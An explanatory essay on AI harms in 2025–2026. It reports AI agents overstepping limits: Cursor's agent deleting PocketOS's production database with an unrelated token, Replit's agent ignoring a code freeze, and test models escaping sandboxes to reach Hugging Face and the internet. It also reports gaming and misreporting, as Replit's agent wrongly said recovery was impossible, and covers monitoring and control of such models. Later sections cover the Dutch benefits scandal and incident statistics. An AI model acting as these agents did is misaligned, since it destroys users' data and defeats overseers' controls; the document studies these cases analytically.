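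Railway turned out to be right about the backups. Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces a message from 27 April in which Crane said that Railway had recovered the data. Three days later, Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies had confirmed this. Leib's article also mentions 30 hours of chaos, but Crane had already been waiting for 30 hours when he wrote his post, and he was still waiting then.

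The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* also said, wrongly, that the agent had used Railway's interface for AI agents, which gives short-lived access and permits only a fixed list of tools. According to Abdelwahab, Cursor's agent instead sent its command through an older route that programmers' scripts use. Railway had built safer routes but had left the old one open to anyone with a token.

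Because the data was recovered, this case was probably a near miss rather than serious harm. It badly disrupted some small businesses over a weekend, and nobody has published a figure for what it cost them. If Railway had kept no other copies, the same actions by the agent would have permanently destroyed three months of PocketOS's customers' records.

### What the agent missed

The agent did not take into account that a business depended on the volume. Abdelwahab thinks this is typical of agents, which he says have "no real sense of blast radius", meaning how far the damage from an action will spread. In his view, a person knows that staging and production are different even when the software treats them alike. He adds that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going.

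That description is reasonable, but it slightly overstates how much people understand. Crane knew his own business well, and he did not know what the token could do either. A competent programmer who was unsure about deleting something would have checked or asked first.

A good guess was not enough, as some invented figures show. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a volume holds only test data. Deleting it saves $10 worth of time if the agent is right and costs the company $50,000 if it is wrong. The expected gain is 0.95 × $10, or $9.50, and the expected loss is 0.05 × $50,000, or $2,500. The agent would have to be more than 99.98% sure for the deletion to be worth it, and checking might take a minute. A model could become much better at identifying volumes and still make this mistake if it gave too little weight to the harm a wrong guess would do.

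The agent also had written rules against guessing and against running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. The command it sent to Railway was not a git command, so it did not literally break the second rule. A new employee would have understood that a rule against destroying code applies even more to destroying the customer database.

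An agent may break even a rule that covers the case exactly. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands, and a Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug. Crane concludes that written instructions can influence a model but cannot stop it.

Both men had reasons to tell the story as they did. Crane was angry with his suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. Railway had customers to reassure, and Abdelwahab attributes the deletion partly to the nature of a "next word predictor". That explanation is incomplete, because the agent would have done no lasting damage if Railway had handled its command the way it handled a click on its website. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route, so if the same agent made the same mistake with the same token, PocketOS would have two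 days to undo it.

### A freeze without a lock

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS case, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform where people build programs by telling an AI agent what they want. The agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. Its access was part of the product, whereas PocketOS's agent used a token that its owners had forgotten about or misjudged.

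Lemkin's project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system, but the agent was evidently still able to make changes. If the freeze had removed the agent's permission to alter the database, the commands would have failed however the agent interpreted its instructions. The loss therefore depended both on the agent disregarding an order and on the platform having no other safeguard to stop it.

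This data was also recovered. According to Vanlightly in *Remediation*, the agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway, and it worked.

Within days, Vanlightly came across another case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out. Crane mentions a Cursor user who asked the agent to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, personal data and the computer's operating system. Agents like these usually run with the permissions of the person who starts them, so they can delete whatever that person can. Most people never notice how much that is, because they would never try to erase their own operating system.

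These last reports come from users, who are much more likely to post after losing a dissertation than after an agent finds their duplicates without trouble. The reports therefore show that such losses happen, but not how often.

### The agents' apologies

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane describes this reply as a confession and took it as proof that the agent knew the rules it was breaking. Replit's agent called its own deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

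A language model generates such a reply the way it generates any other text, by predicting what fits with what came before. In Crane's case, the preceding text included the rules, a record of the commands and a question from the owner of the deleted database. An apologetic list of broken rules is a likely continuation, whether or not it identifies what caused the deletion. The Verge sensibly advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot.

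Some of the details can be checked, and Railway confirmed the command and the token. But Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, so even its account of the damage was unreliable. Its claim to have panicked is even less reliable, because a list of its commands would look the same whether or not it had panicked, and people who write about deleting a database by mistake very often say they panicked.

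PocketOS's agent also wrote that it "didn't understand what I was doing before doing it". This is no evidence either way about genuine understanding, because the man in Searle's room could hand out the same sentence in Chinese without knowing what it meant, and a system that understood a great deal could write it too.

The apologies are better evidence about functional competence. Once the deletion was part of the conversation, the model correctly classed it with the git commands that the rule prohibited, called it "far worse", and wrote that it should have asked first or looked for a non-destructive solution. So the model could apply the rule to a new case, but it did not do so before deleting the database. This resembles the failure of the models that defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then did not follow it. It also makes it less likely that the system had no grasp at all of what deletion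 means, which is the simplest version of the sceptic's explanation.

An experiment could test whether the guess caused the deletion. Someone would reconstruct the situation just before the command and run the agent from there 100 times, then another 100 times with an added line stating that the volume held live customer data. If the agent deleted the volume in 30 of the first 100 runs and in none of the second, the false guess contributed to the deletion. Thirty deletions in both sets would leave the agent's explanation plausible but unsupported. Crane reported no such test.

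An agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last one. Unless somebody has saved notes for it, an apology in one session, like a refusal, gives no protection in the next, whether or not the remorse was real.

### Past a limit that people had set

The agent at PocketOS had no means of deleting the volume, so it looked for one and used a token that PocketOS had created for another purpose. Häggström's reply to Searle gives reason to expect such steps. Still, everything known about the case fits an agent that was trying to finish its task and misjudged the consequences. It might well have left the volume alone if it had known that the volume was live.

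When a system works around a limit that people set on purpose, its behavior is harder to explain as an error. AI companies and a government laboratory reported several possible cases in 2026, all from testing or training.

The evidence is weakest in the four incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. Since the model was supposed to break into mock targets, the access alone does not show that Claude disregarded a limit.

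Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and passed on only 9.2 million records, about 2% of the total, so four in 481 million is not the chance that a connected model will misbehave. Claude itself did the second stage, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

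The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate on this test could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its generally available models, so ordinary users would be unlikely to see anything like this rate.

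OpenAI reported a more serious incident during its own tests of its models' hacking skills, which were also run with reduced safeguards. The models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, then those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and calls the episode "misaligned model activity".

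In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and using them with tools. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company has trained its most advanced models without a live internet connection. Its strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

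Talking to a chatbot harms nobody, but OpenAI gave up eleven days of work on its most valuable models. It evidently worried less about the size of the breach than about the failure of a restriction. It had also had earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes a pause that OpenAI announced in August, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

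Anthropic said that month that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. The British test suggests how much of this behaviour the guardrails have to prevent, but it does not refute Anthropic's claim, because the testers had removed some of them.

People asked for hacking in most of these tests, a fact that those who see people as the danger could cite. The tests are therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves when someone asks it to tidy up a spreadsheet. But the testers asked for attacks on mock targets. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its models inside Hugging Face or the agent in the September training run on the internet at all, so these actions were autonomous.

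None of them requires a wish to escape or to hurt anyone. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and a model may come to treat a blocked connection as one more technical problem, much as Cursor's agent treated the credential mismatch. PocketOS's agent apparently misunderstood what it was deleting, and a correct understanding might have stopped it, as Marcus would expect. But a model can get around a barrier without any such mistake. It may represent the barrier accurately and give no weight to the reason people put it there, which is closer to Russell's worry about goals that leave something out. Such a model would be more dangerous if it understood computer networks better.

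### Why METR thought a catastrophe unlikely

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic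 had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no tests of their own. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or black out passages but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

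Their judgement gives some support to people who find the limits of AI reassuring. Models that cannot carry out a long and difficult plan cannot carry out a catastrophic one, whatever they might do if they were more capable. But this reassurance depends on the models' current limits, and models can improve. It also applies only to catastrophes. The Opus model that deleted PocketOS's database was older than the models METR was judging in July, and it needed only one command and a working token.

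How long the reassurance holds depends partly on how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, examined the risk of such acceleration and drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

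## The Dutch childcare benefit scandal and harm without malice or malfunction

A risk model in the Netherlands played a part in a national scandal while doing what its designers had built it to do, unlike the agent at PocketOS, which did something nobody had asked for. Over several years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back childcare benefits they had already spent.

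The Dutch government refunds part of the cost of childcare to parents who work or study, and about 583,000 households receive this benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance, before checking the claim, and settles the difference later, which helps honest parents but also makes fraud easier. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The tax authority had focused more on fraud since 2011, partly because politicians wanted it to, and the Bulgarian case added to the pressure. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives this background and describes the risk model in detail.

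### What the score measured

The tax authority's benefits office began using the model in 2013. Staff trained it on past applications found to be correct or incorrect. For each new application, the model added up points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and produced a score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that these were the top 100 from each month's run, while the office said they were in principle all applications scoring above 0.8, plus the next highest.

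One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer added 8 points, as did a missing answer, and the other subtracted 1. The 8 points evidently went to people who were not Dutch, since the office's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk, though she added that it was never enough by itself for a high score. A parent with both a Dutch and a foreign passport counted as Dutch. Documents confirm that the tax authority used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, though the authority says it started in 2013.

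A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully. The scorecards had no indicator for lawful residence, so a French nurse who was entitled to the benefit got the same extra points as somebody living in the country unlawfully. The regulator concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. It also warned organisations that they can discriminate through data processing without intending to.

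The indicator disappeared in October 2018, but only because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict errors. The tax authority said that better public information and an improved application form had reduced mistakes. If so, many of the errors the model had learned from probably came from people who found the form confusing, not from fraudsters. The model could not distinguish between the two because its training data labelled both kinds of application "incorrect". A careful official would want to know which kind an application was before taking drastic action.

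A high score did limited damage by itself. The office could delay payment and ask for documents, and if these were in order, it paid the benefit and any arrears. The director said the aim was to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments later. But staff could not see which indicators had produced a score, so they knew a file was suspect without knowing what to look for. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they could then label the parent a fraudster for any error they found, however small. The model was a connected system because staff acted on its scores.

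### How a missing signature became a debt

Amnesty International relied largely on a parliamentary inquiry report for the repayment rules, Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag's *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020). If the childcare contract was missing a signature, or a parent had paid her own share of the cost late or incompletely, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid her and stop all future benefits.

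Suppose childcare costs a low-income family €18,000 a year. The family gets the maximum refund of 96%, or €17,280, and has to pay the other €720 itself, but it pays only €620. A proportionate rule would reclaim the same fraction of the benefit as the fraction of the cost left unpaid. That fraction is 100/18,000, so the family would owe €96. Under the strict rule it owes the full €17,280, or 180 times as much. A rich family that also underpaid by €100 would owe about €6,000 under the same rule, because its refund covers only a third of the cost.

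The whole debt was due at once. Parents could normally ask to pay in instalments, but not if the office decided they had acted with intent or gross negligence. Once it had labelled a parent a fraudster, the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence if she owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Both families in the example would have crossed the first threshold. A debt of that size is not evidence of what a parent intended, and the office used the €3,000 limit only to process thousands of instalment requests more quickly.

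Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up. The tax authority had to show that its new data-driven fraud checks paid for themselves, so it had a reason to reclaim as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

### What did not depend on the score

Much of this would have happened without the model. Uijlenbroek (2020), who ran the tax authority from 2017 to 2020, told the inquiry in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* that many parents had got into trouble between 2010 and 2015. The model came into use only in 2013, and the repayment rules applied regardless of an application's score.

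The office also found suspects in other ways. A special team looked for childcare agencies that organised fraud, usually after a tip from the police or another public body, and then examined the parents who used them. It sometimes looked up those parents' risk scores, but the tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the team never used the model to choose its cases.

By a rough calculation, the model picked out at most a quarter of the victims if staff checked only the top 100 applications each month. It would have sent them 1,200 files a year, or 7,200 from 2013 to 2018. By the end of April 2023 the government had recognised over 29,000 parents as victims, according to BOinK's *Korte samenvatting 14e voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie* (2023), a summary by a parents' association. The figure of a quarter assumes that every file belonged to a different victim. The true share could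 be much lower, since many of the files were probably in order, or higher if staff really checked every application that scored above 0.8.

| What happened to parents | What brought it about | Did it need the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The office held up their benefit and asked for documents | A high score, or a suspicion about their childcare agency | Only in some cases |
| They had to repay everything after a small error | The tax authority's strict reading of the law | No |
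| They could not pay in instalments | The €3,000 and €10,000 limits | No |
| Nobody told them what was wrong | Officials' refusal to explain, and scores that came without reasons | In part |
| They faced more suspicion if they were foreign | The nationality indicator, and officials' own searches | In part |

Officials discriminated even without a model. In one case, tax inspectors had traced false returns by 120 to 150 people to a single internet address, which they linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In January 2014 the benefits office responded by retrieving data on all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, could not find out why the office had gone so far beyond the original suspects. Amnesty International describes this as an investigation of all 6,047 people, but the tax authority says it took no further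 action against them. The regulator could not confirm this. Amnesty also cites officials who called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

The model contributed to the scandal by steering some checks towards foreign parents and giving the people doing the checking no reasons for its selections. Amnesty, whose report is mainly about the model, calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal, which seems right.

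### Resignation, fines and compensation

The inquiry reported in December 2020 that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority had all failed, often under political pressure to fight fraud, according to the trade publisher Nextens. The whole cabinet resigned the following month.

Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's timeline, lists two fines on the tax authority. The first, of €2.75 million in December 2021, was for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The second, of €3.7 million in April 2022, was for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which the authority had kept for years without a legal basis and which contained incorrect data. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports the regulator's chairman as saying that, in the first case, the unlawful use of an algorithm had breached people's right not to be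 discriminated against. That is true of the nationality indicator, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) shows that the fine was also for keeping Dutch parents' second nationalities on file, which the model never used.

By the end of 2025 the government had assessed all of the roughly 69,000 parents who had applied for compensation. Those it recognised as victims received at least €30,000 each, and €40,400 on average. Many had lost more than that. By June 2026 over 20,000 had claimed for additional damage, and the government expected about 26,000 claims in total, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The committee that used to handle these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government has opened quicker routes, which mostly pay standard amounts, and aims to finish by the end of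 2027. One of these routes produced about 75 signed settlements in its first six months.

The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The state secretary responsible called this incorrect and incomplete, because the old postal records show only that the tax authority sent its standard letters, not whether or how parents answered them. Officials could settle this only by assessing every parent again, which the state secretary has ruled out. If NRC is right, the scandal had far fewer victims than there were compensated parents.

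### The slope and the avalanche

The scandal was not misuse, because the benefits office did not set out to ruin honest families, and it was hardly an accident, because the model flagged the kind of application it was meant to flag. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing risks into misuse and accidents leaves out cases like this. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a person misused the technology or a system went wrong. The causes often lie earlier, in the incentives and institutions around that person or system.

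Their test is to imagine that one person had behaved differently. If a more honest user or a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm, the usual categories work well. If the risk would have stayed much the same, the cause is structural. They compare structural causes to those of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

If an engineer had deleted the nationality indicator in 2013, staff would have checked fewer foreign parents and more Dutch ones, and a missing signature would have cost those Dutch parents their whole benefit. A kinder official would still have had to apply the €3,000 limit. But a law that reclaimed only the disputed share would have cut the low-income family's debt from €17,280 to €96, whichever files the model selected and whoever reviewed them.

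Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that technology and its surroundings shape each other. Before the First World War, European trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to spread the war. AI that could track down hidden nuclear submarines might also push a frightened government to strike first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The Dutch case mostly shows surroundings shaping the effects of technology, since existing rules determined what could happen to a family with a high score. Still, the tax authority's need to earn back the cost of its data-driven checks is a small example of technology changing incentives.

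Not all of their evidence has held up. They blamed Uber's fatal crash in Tempe partly on engineers who had turned off emergency braking for fear of looking bad beside competitors. The NTSB's report, published later that year, gave mainly technical reasons for disabling it. Uber's decision to halve its test crews is a better example of their point.

### Reckless, but not malicious

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a third perspective to accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher Krueger (2023) wanted people to stop dividing risks into those two categories unless they added caveats. He was writing about AI that might wipe out humanity. He expects companies to release dangerous systems recklessly, because most people are a little selfish and will accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves.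 He argued that calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He later explained that he objected to the pairing more than to either word.

Several people who replied thought he was giving up a useful distinction. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that an AI might kill everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, or because they wanted it to. Byrnes said he needs words for the difference because newcomers tend to assume the second. He also disagreed that calling something an accident excuses anyone. If a man drives with his eyes shut on a dare and crashes into a store, people call it an accident and still blame him.

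Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would be a better label, because researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for someone else. Rohin Shah thought Krueger had the connotations backwards. He wrote that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful.

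A commenter called zeshen argued that the categories are useful because they call for different remedies. If an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop, film sets need better safety rules. School shootings call for different laws and better security, and wars call for diplomacy. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns and that he could not recall any writing in which the distinction had helped. This does not really answer the argument, which was about remedies rather than how closely AI resembles a gun.

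Byrnes conceded that the two categories do not cover every case. Two countries could each tell an AI system to win a war, and the systems could between them kill everyone without either system disobeying or either country being a "bad actor".

The Dutch model falls into the same gap, so the case supports Krueger's view that harms do not divide simply into accidents and misuse. It also fits his remark in the discussion that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Amnesty International recounts that in 2016 and 2017 four advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could get people into serious financial trouble. The harm may have lacked malice, but many people were at fault. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the office had been disproportionately harsh on a group of 232 families, and an official committee later concluded that the office had deliberately sought out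 the limits of enforcement and overstepped them.

The replies to Krueger were also right, because it matters whether anybody wanted the outcome. The officials wanted to recover money, under rules the courts had failed to restrain and with politicians urging them on, and their successors would have wanted the same. If a few officials had instead wanted to ruin honest parents, the government could have solved most of the problem by dismissing them. Stopping malicious users would have prevented almost none of the harm, even though human decisions caused nearly all of it.

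To find the remedy, it helps to ask not only whether anyone intended the harm but also whether the system did what its designers wanted. Nobody wanted the Cruise taxi to drag a woman along a street in San Francisco either, but its software had failed, so the obvious first step was to repair it. The Dutch model largely did what its designers wanted, which is a reason to look at the rules and incentives around it.

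In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the Dutch tax authority to plan tests of its automated selection tools. The regulator's *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) confirms that the plan arrived on time. Such tests might detect another nationality indicator, but not a rule that turns a missing €100 into a debt of €17,280, because that rule is not in the software.

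## What the incident records say about misuse and accident

The crash in Tempe and the Dutch benefit scandal show that serious harm can happen without malice. Finding out whether most of the danger still comes from people who mean harm requires records of many incidents, counted in the same way.

The largest count comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which combines three public databases. Editors compile two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, case by case. The third belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and groups news reports into events. The researchers dropped OECD reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, merged duplicates, and counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, about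 two thirds of them from the OECD alone.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the records and news articles for each incident and chose one main type of risk from a list of 24 in seven groups. It had to quote the words that supported each label. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

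"Malicious actors and misuse" was the largest group, with 3,828 incidents (43%). "AI system safety, failures and limitations" made up 13%. On these figures, misuse appears more than three times as common as accident.

The safety group contains only some of the accidents. Under the coding rules, it includes a car that fails to brake or an agent that deletes files. A chatbot's misleading answer counts as misinformation instead, and a biased score counts as discrimination, even if nobody intended either. The misuse group fits its name better, because it covers only people who deliberately use AI to do harm. The remaining 57% mixes accidents, structural harm and some deliberate acts, such as collecting personal data without consent. On these figures, misuse is the largest single class of reported incidents, but not the majority.

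Allmendinger and colleagues also had the model label whether each system was being used for its intended purpose. They print the instructions and include the labels in their public data, but their paper gives no totals. Totals would not show how much harm people intend, because someone can use a system for its intended purpose and still mean to do harm, as when a teenager humiliates a classmate with an app sold for turning ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

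### Where most of the misuse drops out

Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether companies warn investors about the harm their AI systems do. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, have to describe their important risks in regular filings. The researchers could make the comparison for 1,901 incidents, in which a registered company had supplied or used the system and had filed reports both before and after. In this smaller set the order reverses:

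| Group | All 9,001 incidents | The 1,901 matched to filings |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 43% | 8% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 13% | 30% |
| The other five groups | 44% | 62% |

Part of the reason is that it is usually easier to tell whose system was involved in an accident than in misuse. In December 2018, a machine punctured a can of bear repellent in a New Jersey warehouse that was immediately known to be Amazon's, and 24 workers went to hospital. Someone who sees a fake doctor recommend a cream on Facebook usually cannot tell who made the video or what program they used. Of the 3,828 misuse incidents, 1,706 (45%) have no organisation recorded as having supplied or used the AI system.

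Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports a similar gap in the AI Incident Database, where the developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta, which owns both platforms, but leave out which tools the scammers used.

Missing names are only part of the explanation. The other 2,122 misuse incidents name somebody, yet only about 150 are in the smaller set. Most of the rest must involve people and organisations that file nothing with the SEC, as do 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents overall. These non-filers include private AI companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

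About 4% of the misuse incidents remained after the matching, compared with roughly half of the safety incidents. The matched set is therefore a poor guide to how common misuse is, though a fair guide to the reported problems of large listed companies. A lawyer at a car maker and a fraud detective could each describe their own cases accurately and still disagree about whether AI harm is mostly accidental.

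### A growing share of intended harm

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses language models to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database. MIT reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by humans rather than AI. The share involving fraud also grew, while the share that came from systems too weak or unreliable for their task fell. Across all years, MIT classes about half of the incidents as intentional. Incidents involving malicious actors are the largest group, and the vast majority of these are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

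An older automatic classification on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page labels 416 of 988 incidents (42%) intentional, 560 (57%) unintentional and 12 neither. It names AI as the main cause in 699, humans in 281 and something else in 8. The difference between 42% and the more recent figure of about half is only weak evidence that the intentional share is rising, because the classification method has also changed.

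These counts also show that "intentional" does not always mean malicious. Of the 416 intentional incidents, at least 416 − 281 − 8 = 127 were caused mainly by AI, even if all 281 human-caused incidents and all 8 with another cause were intentional. Under the classification, a harm is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing some goal, which could include a company's ordinary business goals. The share of incidents with a malicious person behind them may therefore be lower than the share labelled intentional.

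MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how far the labels can be trusted. Two reviewers with a background in AI research each classified 10 incidents and then agreed on final answers, which the researchers compared with the answers of eight language models. Every model's answers were closer to the final answers than the reviewers' initial answers were to each other on three questions: who caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose. This is encouraging for the finding about intent, but ten incidents are very few, and MIT plans a larger test.

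According to Booth, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in reports before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake videos (AI-made fakes of real people) have outnumbered those involving all three combined. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022. The trend is probably real, since people can see for themselves that convincing fake video has become cheap to make.

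The number of accidents can rise even as their share of recorded incidents falls. Suppose a database gains 40 cases of misuse and 60 accidents in one year, and 320 cases of misuse and 90 accidents in a year a few years later. Accidents fall from 60% to 22% of the new cases, although their number rises by half.

New kinds of accident also take time to show up. In an earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the number of incidents attributed to fully autonomous systems had fallen each year since 2022, and humans controlled the system in the large majority of cases. Agents have become much more widely used since. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026 and notes a cluster involving agents. Seven were failures of agents or similar tools during ordinary work, including the deletion at PocketOS. In another,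 Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. The group for hacking and other hostile uses of AI systems had only five incidents, while the largest group, scams that used faked media, had 22.

### The Arup video call

The best-known fraud of this kind cost the British engineering firm Arup about $25 million. Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024, and Arup confirmed a few months later that it was the victim. An employee in the firm's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a trick at first, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking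 with head office.

The AI produced only images and voices. It had no access to Arup's accounts, and the company said that nobody had compromised its internal systems. The AI was connected to the bank through the employee, who was authorized to make payments and believed the instructions were real.

The AI was dangerous here because it worked well, whereas Marcus worries about systems that work badly. It did not need any understanding of money. If the faces had flickered or the voices had sounded odd, the employee might have acted on their first suspicion.

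The case strongly supports the view that people are the danger, because the loss was serious, the fraudsters intended it, and there would have been no call without them. But people have impersonated company bosses for a long time, and AI removed a safeguard that most firms had never thought of as one. Before, they could assume that a familiar face and voice on a live call belonged to the person they knew.

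### What the records leave out

All these databases depend heavily on news reports. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents, that not all of those reach the database, and that part of the recent rise reflects greater press interest in AI. The counts also depend on where the editors look. In early 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe and added Croatian and Bulgarian scams from 2023 and 2024 that the database had missed.

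Misuse and accidents can both go unreported. A victim of fraud may be ashamed to report it, or may never learn that the voice on the phone was fake. A company whose agent deletes a database can restore it and tell nobody. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved reported only 33 of 1,901 matched incidents (1.7%) in their own filings. The European Union's AI Act and a California law require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities, and the European reports do not have to be public.

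Whether misuse or accident is more under-reported matters a great deal. The number of recorded incidents of either kind is the true number multiplied by the chance that one gets into the records:

recorded misuse ÷ recorded accidents = (true misuse ÷ true accidents) × (chance of recording misuse ÷ chance of recording an accident).

The misuse group has 43% of incidents and the safety group has 13%, a ratio of about 3.3. If a case of misuse were 3.3 times as likely as an accident to reach the databases, the two would actually be equally common. If it were ten times as likely, accidents would be about three times as common as misuse. Nobody has measured these chances. A bias of this size is quite possible, because a celebrity deepfake makes a better news story than a faulty spreadsheet, and scammers' advertisements are public by design. The bias could also run the other way, because spies and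 competent fraudsters try to go unnoticed, while car crashes happen in public.

The databases also don't record how often people use AI systems without harm. People can judge Waymo's safety record because the company knows how many miles its cars have driven. No comparable figure exists for chatbots or video generators, so if incidents doubled, the systems might have become more dangerous, or twice as many people might just be using them.

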